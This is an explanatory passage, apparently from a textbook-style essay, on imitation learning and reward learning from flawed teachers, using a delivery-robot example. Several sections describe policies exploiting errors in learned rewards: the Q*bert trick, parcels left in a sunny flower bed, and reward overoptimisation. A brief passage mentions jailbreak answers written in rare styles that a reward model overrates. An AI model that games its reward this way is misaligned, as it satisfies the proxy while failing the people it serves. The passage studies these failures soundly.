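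A learner that doesn't allow for the errors also underestimates the gaps between rewards. An 86.2% preference implies a gap of 1.83 between the routes instead of 3. If the robot already knows the step cost and the delivery bonus, it infers a flower-bed penalty of 3.83 instead of 5. As with the wrong β earlier, this does no harm until the roadworks, when the robot values the flower bed at 4.17 and the pavement at 4. A learner that assumes the correct error rate recovers the penalty of 5.

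More comparisons don't cure a systematic error. Suppose the shopkeeper is bored, and a short film gets the equivalent of 2 extra points from her. She then prefers the pavement only 73% of the time, and the learner infers a penalty of 3. A thousand more answers make it more certain of that 3. (Biases in how people choose, covered in the previous section, bend a reward in the same way.)

### Raters who disagree

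Companies usually collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward to all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that reward represents. They call anything that affects an answer but is missing from the learner's input *hidden context*. The main example is the rater's identity, and others are the rater's mood and instructions.

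*Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF* proves that the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory, when it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and the model can give every option its own score. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to an option drawn at random, counting a comparison with itself as one half. This ranking agrees with the ranking by average worth if the noise from hidden context (anything that affects ratings but that the model doesn't see) has the same distribution for every option, is independent between options and isn't too unusual in shape. Under these conditions, random mistakes mostly just increase the number of comparisons needed.

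When people really do want different things, the two rankings can differ. Here are the numbers from one of their proofs, recast as three delivery services:

| Service | Worth to customers | Average worth | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening delivery | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| Locker | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Doorstep | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

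Evening delivery has by far the highest average worth, and 60% of customers prefer it to either alternative. Yet the learned reward ranks the locker first, because the locker beats the doorstep by 90% to 10%, while evening delivery beats the doorstep by only 60% to 40%. Without the doorstep in the comparisons, evening delivery would have come first. So the learned ranking of two options can depend on which other options the company showed.

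Borda count also rewards lying. Assume that the 10% who get little from the locker are among those with no use for evening delivery. If everyone who favors evening delivery claims to prefer the doorstep to the locker, the locker's count falls to 0.40 and evening delivery wins. Evening delivery would still win if only slightly more than a sixth of them lied.

Reward learning can fail a minority with a lot at stake even when everyone rates honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The learned reward is therefore higher when the chatbot leaves the grant out, even though mentioning it would greatly help the low-income minority and only slightly annoy everyone else.

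No algorithm can recover an option's average worth from comparisons alone. Suppose an option is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The votes split evenly, as they would if the option were worth 1 and −3, but the average is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Numerical ratings would give the average if everyone used the scale in the same way, but the people with the most extreme views would then have the most influence.

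They propose learning a spread of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on chatbot comparisons in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model that predicted a spread and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of that spread did so for 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The test favours the method somewhat, because they used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data so that a model could not guess the objective from the prompt. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

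This kind of caution has a drawback when the disagreement is about what people need. Evening delivery is worth 0 to its least satisfied customers, the locker 1 and the doorstep 2, so the cautious learner picks the doorstep, even though it has the lowest average worth of the three.

Sometimes raters disagree because one of them knows more. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets the rationality β depend on both the rater and the question, so that each of four simulated teachers is reliable on a different part of the task. The paper reports training simulated robots with an existing RLHF algorithm, PEBBLE, under different ways of choosing which teacher to ask. On a walking task, choosing teachers at random gave an average score of 259, and always choosing the most reliable one gave 890. On a pole-balancing task the scores were 396 and 756, but they varied so much over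 five runs that the gain is less certain. These gains are best seen as an upper limit, since the algorithm was given each teacher's true β, which no real system has.

### Outperforming the teacher

A learner can use a ranking of poor demonstrations to do better than all of them. Suppose the shopkeeper films three trips of equal length, with three, two and one treads on the flowers, and ranks them in that order from worst to best. A policy cloned from the best trip still treads on the flowers once. A reward learner can infer from the ranking a penalty for each tread, and a planner using that reward then avoids the flowers altogether, although none of the filmed trips did.

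The algorithm that Brown and colleagues built on this idea in 2019 is called T-REX, for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation. For most of their Atari games it worked as follows:

1. Take 12 recorded games, ranked from worst to best. In the main experiments, these came from a reinforcement learning program at different stages of its training.
2. Cut out 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. In each pair, the snippet from the better game starts no earlier than the other, which encourages the reward to rise as the game progresses.
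3. Train a neural network to score the screen, using the Bradley-Terry model, so that the snippet from the better game gets the higher total. The researchers masked the game's own score and the number of lives left, so that the network couldn't simply read them.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

The experiments compared T-REX with two imitation learning methods. Behavioural cloning from observation copies a teacher from recordings that don't include the actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the teacher's.

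| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from observation | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. The comparison slightly favors T-REX, because each score is the best of three training runs. T-REX also had the ranking, which the imitation methods didn't use. Brown and colleagues tried filtering the demonstrations and cloning only the best few, but this never beat cloning all twelve, probably because too little data remained.

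T-REX did not always outperform its demonstrations. It scored 0 in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. When it learned from recordings of novice human players, it easily beat the best human in three games but again failed in two that involve mazes. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best human scored 1,360. With a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, it beat the weaker set of demonstrations but not the stronger set, where it covered a distance of 7.3 and the best demonstration covered 54.6.

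In Pong, extrapolation went wrong because the learned reward came to favour long, close games. This is a plausible reading of the demonstrations, since the demonstrator lost every game and a weak player who is improving loses more slowly. But a longer, closer game is a sign of better play only among weak players. The reward also extrapolated poorly in Q\*bert, where the policy scored well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. A policy that exploits errors in an extrapolated reward can do much worse, as a later section explains.

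T-REX tolerated some errors in the ranking. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When paid online workers ranked the Atari recordings, their majority answers were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, T-REX's score fell from 587 to almost zero. A person doesn't always have to supply the ranking. Assuming that later recordings of a learner are better than earlier ones worked about as well in most of the simulated robot tasks. In the follow-up paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, the ranking comes from adding increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy and assuming that the noisier runs are worse.

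### Declaring how bad the teachers are

Rankings don't help when teachers are equally good at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026) instead uses a declared limit, ε, on each teacher's regret, which is how far the teacher's return falls short of the best possible return. The learner keeps every reward under which all the teachers are within their declared limits.

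Suppose one courier crosses the flowers on one trip in five and another on one trip in ten, and the only thing the robot doesn't know is the penalty w for crossing. The true penalty is 5, so the couriers fall short of the best return by 0.6 and 0.3, and the shopkeeper tells the robot these exact figures as the limits on their shortfalls. The first limit allows any w from 1.25 to 5, and the second raises the lower end to 1.67. More teachers can narrow this range but not widen it.

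The paper proves that a learner can identify the goal from teachers who are all far from optimal, if together they rule out every seriously wrong reward. In one experiment, a grid contained 20 shortcut portals, and each simulated teacher knew about only one. The error, measured as how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, dropped from 0.389 with one teacher to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high reward to whatever the teachers do often, and most of them missed any given portal. The paper also constructs cases in which ranking methods like T-REX stay wrong by a fixed amount, but it does not test these methods in its experiments.

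A second test used a small language model and five teachers, each competent with only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one teacher and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

A new teacher is guaranteed to narrow the set of rewards if she visits new states or tries new actions and her declared limit is small enough. The paper's sufficient condition is strict. If earlier teachers covered 100 combinations of state and action, and the new teacher spends 20% of her time outside them, her limit must be below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards of all combinations add up to 1. A higher limit may still narrow the set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

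Many rewards also fit the declarations. As in ordinary IRL, a reward that is the same everywhere always fits. In the couriers' case, penalties below 2, which make the flower bed the better route, remain possible. The paper therefore adds a rule for choosing the reward that puts the teachers furthest ahead of a policy known to be bad. If the bad policy always crosses the flowers, the rule gives a penalty of 5, the largest allowed. That is correct only because the shopkeeper's limits were exact. If she had declared twice the true shortfalls, the rule would have given a penalty of 8.

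Nobody may know the limits, so the paper suggests treating them as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening gradually. Tightening them too far is a worse error than leaving them too loose, because it can exclude the truth. If the shopkeeper had declared 0.3 for the first courier instead of 0.6, the allowed range would have ended at 3.5, and no further demonstrations could have brought back the true penalty of 5.

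## Imitators in states the demonstrations did not cover

Even flawless demonstrations can leave an imitator badly prepared. The better the demonstrator performs the task, the less often she gets into trouble, so her demonstrations rarely show how to recover from it.

Suppose the delivery robot has a route of 100 steps, and at each step it has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong action. If it gets back on course at once, each mistake costs one step, and it loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step per trip on average. If it never recovers, a mistake at step t loses that step and all the later ones, which is 101 − t steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1), so the average loss is

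Σ (101 − t) × 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37 steps,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to 100. This growth in the damage from a small error rate is called compounding error. It is easiest to see at a lower error rate. With a 0.1% chance of error per step and no recovery, the robot loses 4.9 steps on a route of 100 and 18.8 on a route of 200, so doubling the route nearly quadruples the loss. With immediate recovery, the loss only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

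Ross and Bagnell proved a general version in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) restates it as a bound on the learner's regret against the expert. If the learner guesses the expert's action wrongly with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its regret is at most of the order of min(H, εH²), where H is the horizon. The bound assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that each step is worth between 0 and 1. It doesn't assume that the robot can recover from a mistake, so it also covers a robot that stays lost. A clone that is 99% accurate on held-back recordings might therefore lose 1 step or 37, and there is no way to tell which from the recordings.

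Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a learner with error rate ε loses about εH². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would solve that example perfectly after a single demonstration. They asked what any algorithm could achieve with N demonstrations when there are |S| states and the expert may follow a different rule at every step. The best achievable worst-case regret is on the order of |S|H²/N, and plain cloning achieves it. Even questioning the expert during N practice runs does not improve this rate. In the hard cases, the learner still reaches states it has never seen, where it doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action leads, and a wrong move loses a lot of reward.

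### Asking about the robot's own mistakes

Questions are more useful when mistakes can be undone. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing demonstrations like this:

1. Clone the expert from ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the clone and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of those states.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

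The shopkeeper's steering corrections near the garden wall were labels of this kind.

How much this helps depends on the *recoverability* parameter μ. It is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = max [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all states s, actions a and steps, and Q is the return when the expert makes every later decision. If the shopkeeper needs two steps to undo a wrong turn, μ is 2. If the robot can fall into a canal at the first step, μ is 100.

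Any policy's regret is the sum of what its actions lose, in this sense, over the states it visits itself. A robot that errs on 1% of its own states makes one mistake in 100 steps on average, so it loses at most μ steps. DAgger trains the robot on the states it visits. A clone's 1% error rate applies only to the shopkeeper's states, so the clone may stay lost on a street where she could have recovered in two steps.

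In Foster and colleagues' analysis, DAgger's regret is on the order of μH · log|Π| / n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of practice runs with expert labels. The standard analysis of cloning has H² in place of μH, so with a horizon H of 100 and μ = 2, DAgger's bound is fifty times lower. In the canal example, the two bounds are equal.

### Counting trips instead of steps

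For more than a decade, this was the standard theoretical argument for DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of the gap came from how theorists had counted errors.

A clone that departs from the shopkeeper's behaviour on 1% of its trips loses at most 1 step in 100 on average, even if each departure ruins the whole trip. The clone that lost 37 steps did much worse because it had a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, which means a departure on 63% of trips. Such a policy is easy to rule out, because if it disagrees with the shopkeeper on 63% of her trips, the chance that it matches her on all of ten recorded trips is about 1 in 23,000. With the same error rate per step, a longer route would expose it in even fewer trips.

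The argument also avoids the problem of distribution shift. Until the first disagreement, the clone and the shopkeeper take exactly the same trip, so the share of trips with a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with the log loss keeps this share low. For a deterministic expert whose policy is among the candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

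regret ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward for a trip and n is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 recorded trips, the bound is 0.85 steps on the 100-step route and 1.7 on a 200-step route. If the only reward is a fixed sum on delivery, R stays the same and the length of the route drops out altogether.

The result depends on whether the policy *shares parameters*, meaning that the same network chooses the action at every step. If each step has its own rule, there is much more to learn, and the quadratic penalty returns. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors. Rewards are at most 1 per step, and |Πₕ| is the number of candidate rules at one step.

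| | Cloning with log loss | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | H · log\|Π\| / n | μH · log\|Π\| / n |
| A separate rule for each step | H² · log\|Πₕ\| / n | μH · log\|Πₕ\| / n |

DAgger has a clear advantage only in the bottom row, and Foster and colleagues note that virtually all practical work on imitation falls in the top row. They also construct a task with two states, two candidate policies and μ = 1 in which every algorithm has regret on the order of H/n, whether or not it can query the expert.

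Assuming a deterministic expert is a strong assumption, and the shopkeeper who cut across the flowers on two trips in ten does not meet it. For experts who vary their actions in the same state, the bound shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations has to grow with the square of the horizon, even with DAgger. The growth becomes linear again if no single action raises or lowers the expected return by much.

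Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning networks trained on Walker2d, in which a stick figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the length of an episode from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the reward so that the expert always averaged about 1. As episodes got longer, the clone's regret hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. Because of the rescaling, constant regret means that the clone loses a constant fraction of the reward, so the loss in unscaled points would still grow in proportion to episode length.

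These experiments satisfied the theory's main assumptions by design. The experts always took their preferred action, and each clone had the same network architecture as its expert. In another task, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and regret did rise with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer sequences need a more complex policy. A measure of the expert network's complexity also grew with length, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

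### Continuous actions

Counting trips with no disagreement works when actions are discrete, such as words or chess moves, but not when they are continuous, such as steering angles. If the shopkeeper steers at 10 degrees and the clone at 10.001, they disagree. With finite data, a clone will practically never match her angle exactly, so it counts as disagreeing with her on every trip, and the bound is useless.

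*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable. Stable here means that the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially fast, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. An imitator can destroy this stability by reacting slightly wrongly to its own deviations. If a deviation of 1 millimetre grows by 10% at each step, it reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

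The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. Each expert keeps her own world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would fail to imitate even the recorded behaviour. Any smooth policy that imitates the recordings well makes one of the two worlds unstable.

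This result applies to smooth policies that are deterministic or whose noise doesn't depend on the state. It holds for any algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without access to the environment. Inferring a goal therefore does not avoid the problem if the learner can't find out how the environment responds to its actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways out:

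- *Action chunking* commits the robot to several actions at a time, without reacting to what happens in between. This probably helps because the natural stability of the system can damp small deviations in the meantime.
- A *diffusion policy* generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and its randomness can vary with the state in complicated ways.
- Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out over the states allow even simple cloning to work, provided the expert's own control is stable.

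In a simulation of one of the hard systems from the proof, ordinary cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and predicting actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. Taking random actions, or none, produced larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, so both eventually did better than every learned policy. If the system can be unstable, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

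The need for spread-out data complicates the advice to clean up demonstrations. If the shopkeeper weaves a little as she walks, her recordings contain hundreds of small corrections. Keeping only the straightest trips may throw away the corrections the clone needs to stay on the pavement.

Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet the clones there still worked over 500 steps, even when trained on squared error instead of log loss. The exponential result is a worst case, built from systems designed to be hard, so it doesn't imply that every robot arm will fail. But it means the horizon-free guarantee for discrete actions is no reason to expect a robot arm to avoid compounding error.

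### When no candidate policy matches the teacher

The other key assumption is that the learner could copy the expert exactly, given enough data. A small network trained to imitate a large one often can't. Suppose the best available policy still errs on 0.1% of steps. Extra demonstrations will not lower that rate, so the clone will still lose an average of 4.9 steps on the 100-step route with no recovery. Foster and colleagues confirm that the old dependence on the horizon returns in this situation if the mismatch is measured step by step. It disappears only if some candidate policy meets the stricter condition of closely reproducing the expert's whole trips.

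Asking the expert questions then becomes useful again, for a reason unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. An algorithm that learns from recordings has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger, which queries the expert, can get the first move wrong and learn the correction.

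Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, take this idea further. Suppose the shopkeeper's choice between the left and right paving slabs depends on the weather, the shop windows and her mood, but makes no difference to the delivery. A policy that copies her has to represent all of this. Her value function, which gives the expected return of each action if she then carries on, can ignore it. Their algorithm, OVI, only has to represent the value function:

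1. Run the policy learned so far up to step h, and ask the expert what she would do in the states it reaches.
2. Among the candidate value functions, pick the one under which her answers beat the learner's choices by the most.
3. Make the learner more likely to take the actions that this function rates highly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, average the resulting policies for step h, and move on to the next step.

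The learner never sees a reward. But if the true value function is among the candidates, a learner that does well under the least favourable candidate must also do well under the true one. The number of questions then depends on the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. However, the guarantee scales worse with the horizon than those for cloning or DAgger. In the basic version, the number of questions it requires grows with the fifth power of the horizon, even when the total reward is fixed.

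Viano and colleagues also prove that the questions are necessary. They describe two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions where a learner that has only recordings needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. The value function may rate two actions as equally good even though the expert always takes the same one. A learner that chooses between them at random then enters states that no recording covers.

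Another of their results shows that a learner given the exact true reward and allowed to question the expert still needs, in the worst case, a number of practice runs proportional to the number of states. The reward specifies which states are good but not which actions lead to them, so a reward learner can plan in unfamiliar states only if it also has a model of the environment or can explore.

Viano and colleagues compared OVI with cloning, DAgger and SPOIL, a value-based method that works from recordings, in four simple simulated control tasks. The expert's network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Each method had either ten expert demonstrations or ten rounds of questions, and they repeated every run with 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 units per layer but deteriorated as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size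 and still performed well with two units per layer. DAgger's decline shows that asking the expert is not enough if the learner must reproduce all her answers. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI with a single policy for all steps, which the proofs don't cover. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for language models.

### Matching the states as well as the actions

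An imitator can also learn to recover without asking anyone what to do, if it can practise. In GAIL, an adversarial method that Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the learner uses reinforcement learning to earn high scores from a classifier that tries to tell its state-action pairs from the expert's. If the robot drifts towards the wall, where the shopkeeper never goes, the classifier learns to give it a low score. The robot can then raise its score by returning, even though nobody has shown it how.

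Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, explain the difference from cloning by asking what each method matches. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at time t)

A policy's return is the average reward under ρ, divided by 1 − γ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. GAIL trains the policy to match the expert's ρ directly, so the effect of a mismatch in ρ on the return is multiplied by 100 only once. Cloning matches only the actions in the expert's states. A small error there can cause a mismatch in ρ up to 100 times as large, and its effect on the return is then multiplied by 100 again. The bound on the loss of return therefore grows with the square of the effective horizon for cloning,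 but only linearly for GAIL.

However, the two bounds start from different errors, and matching ρ closely is harder than predicting the expert's actions. GAIL also has to run in the real environment or a good simulator, and its training may fail, as it seems to have done in most of Brown and colleagues' Atari games. Rajaraman and colleagues demonstrate more cleanly that knowing the dynamics reduces compounding error. Their algorithm is given the exact dynamics, copies the expert in every state in the recordings, and elsewhere chooses actions so that its overall pattern of visits resembles the expert's. For a deterministic expert, its regret is of the order of |S|H^1.5/N or better, compared with |S|H²/N for cloning, which is a tenfold improvement at a horizon of 100, ignoring constants.

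GAIL is an imitation method that resembles reward learning, since the classifier's score is a kind of learned reward. But the learner scores best when the classifier can't distinguish it from the expert, so GAIL trains it to reproduce her mistakes too.

### A robot that decides when to ask

In its original form, DAgger requires the expert to label every state the robot reaches with the correct action, which takes a lot of her time. In many later versions, a person watches the robot and takes over when it struggles, but one person can't watch a whole fleet. In *robot-gated* methods, the robot determines when a person should take over.

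*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) bases this decision on Robometer-4B, a general-purpose model that estimates from the robot's video how much of the task it has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for help if progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 steps and is at least 0.05 below its recent peak, because it may have dropped something. It also calls for help if progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 steps, because it is probably stuck. A person then finishes the attempt by remote control, and the researchers add the recording to the training data and retrain the policy.

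They first tested whether the rule recognises failures, on 150 attempts at each of four simulated tasks. They scored it by averaging the share of failed attempts in which the robot called for help and the share of successful attempts in which it did not. At its most accurate setting, the rule scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than all five rival methods. It was less accurate when set to call for help sooner. On one task, it scored 0.95 when it called after an average of 39% of the allotted time, and 0.80 when it called after 18%.

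They then ran two rounds of corrections with a real robot arm on four tasks, using settings they had chosen in simulation. The baselines were ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when a state looks new or risky, and Diff-DAgger, which does so when the policy is uncertain about its next action. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot succeeded on its own.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
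|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between 80% and 70% is only two attempts. The steady improvement on all four tasks is better evidence than any single comparison.

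Li and colleagues also measured the return on human effort, the success rate with help available divided by one plus the share of attempts in which a person had to step in. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time and needs help in half its attempts scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. Reward-DAgger had the best score in nine of the twelve combinations of task and round. In the real-robot tests, however, when the robot called for help, a person only judged whether the situation was still recoverable, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if it was.

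The method responds only after there is evidence of failure, and it may take several seconds to detect that the robot is stuck. That delay is acceptable when an arm has missed a grasp, because a person can easily correct the mistake. The method would be little use for a robot moving beside a canal, which could fall in before the failure was detected.

A learned reward model produces the progress score, but the policy is not trained to maximise it. If the score is wrong, the robot may interrupt somebody needlessly or miss a failure, but it still learns from what the person does. Li and colleagues chose this design partly because policies trained directly on imperfect learned rewards may exploit the errors without completing the task.

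## Learned rewards under optimisation

Unlike Li and colleagues' method, most reward learning trains the policy to score as highly as it can on the learned reward. This makes overestimates more harmful than underestimates. If the learned reward is too high for a bad route, the robot learns to take that route, whereas if it is too low for a good route, the robot takes another good route and loses little.

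Suppose the learned reward is far too high for one route in 1,000 and about right for the rest. A robot that picks routes at random takes an overrated one on 0.1% of its trips. A robot that draws 1,000 routes at random and takes the one with the highest learned reward ends up on an overrated route on 63% of its trips. If it draws 5,000 routes, that rises to 99%.

An imitator also reaches states where it is unreliable, but only by accident, because behavioural cloning does not select for them. These states become rarer as the imitator fits the teacher more closely. In reward learning, a more thorough search for high reward leads to more states where the learned reward is wrong.

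*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example, adapted here to the delivery robot. The robot initially leaves 49% of its parcels in the customer's porch, 49% by the gate and 2% in the flower bed. The true quality of these places is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. But the shopkeeper judges deliveries from photographs, so the learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% brightness of the picture. The brightness is 0.2 in the shady porch, 0.1 by the gate and 1 in the sunny flower bed, which makes the learned rewards 0.62, 0.40 and 0.64. Although the learned reward has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality across the robot's ordinary trips, a robot that maximises it leaves every parcel in the flower bed, the place with the lowest true quality.

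### How small must the error be?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), calls this an *error-regret mismatch*: the learned reward has a low error on its training data, but the policy that is best for it has high regret. The paper asks which training data rule this out. As Lukas Fluri explains in a summary, the answer depends on two numbers, a tolerated error ε and a tolerated regret L. Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The training data have some distribution D over pairs of state and action, and D is *safe* if the following holds for every possible learned reward:

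- if its average error under D, as a fraction of the true reward's range, is at most ε,
- then every policy that is optimal for it has a true regret below L.

The good news is a theorem. If D gives some probability to every pair, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make D safe. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D(s, a) × L

where J is the return of a policy, R is the true reward, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the least covered pair. Returns can't vary by more than the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so the first two factors multiply to at most 1/√2, or 0.707. With a million equally covered pairs and a tolerated regret of 0.1, the permitted error is therefore at most 0.707 × 0.000001 × 0.1, which is about 7 in 100 million.

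The limit is this strict because a small average error can include a large error on a single pair. An average error of 7 in 100 million, if concentrated on one pair, makes the reward for that pair wrong by 7% of the range. An average error of 1% would allow 10,000 of the million pairs to be wrong by the whole range. If the coverage is uneven, the rarest pair determines the limit. Fluri and colleagues show that no proof could improve the bound by more than a factor of √2.

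Nobody trains a reward model to that accuracy, so they also consider the case where ε is fixed in advance. D is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward could be correct everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the maximum reward. Its average error would be below ε, yet the policy would earn the maximum at every step, so no other policy could beat it.

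In some tasks, every data distribution is unsafe. This happens when at least 1/ε bad policies visit entirely separate state-action pairs, because the data can't cover all of them well. With ε = 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be almost absent from the training data. A reward model can overrate answers in one of those rare styles and still look accurate.

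Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis. A distribution is unsafe in this analysis if a single misleading reward fits the data, however unlikely training is to produce that reward. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. I would not read "7 in 100 million" as a target for engineers.

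The theorems are more useful as a guide to what the data should contain. An imitation policy learns most from recordings of good behaviour, with some recoveries from mistakes, but a reward model also needs examples of bad behaviour that it might otherwise score highly and a search might then select.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

How far optimisation can go before it does harm is an empirical question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurements that most later work starts from. Human judgements were too expensive for the thousands of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human:

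1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, always preferring the answer to which it gave the higher score.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons.
3. The researchers optimised a language model against each proxy. They used either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
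4. The gold model scored the results.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the initial policy π₀ and the optimised policy π, which here is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the optimised policy's answers y, in units called nats. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers costs 5.9 nats. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score follows

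- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. To take round numbers, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats and means choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the whole gain has gone.

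Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula does more than fit the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more, which is a little surprising, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy faster.

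The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Independent random noise is not enough. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions with the same variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score is then real and half is noise, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score but never goes down. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of errors that do get worse. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will keep lengthening the answers long after this has stopped being true.

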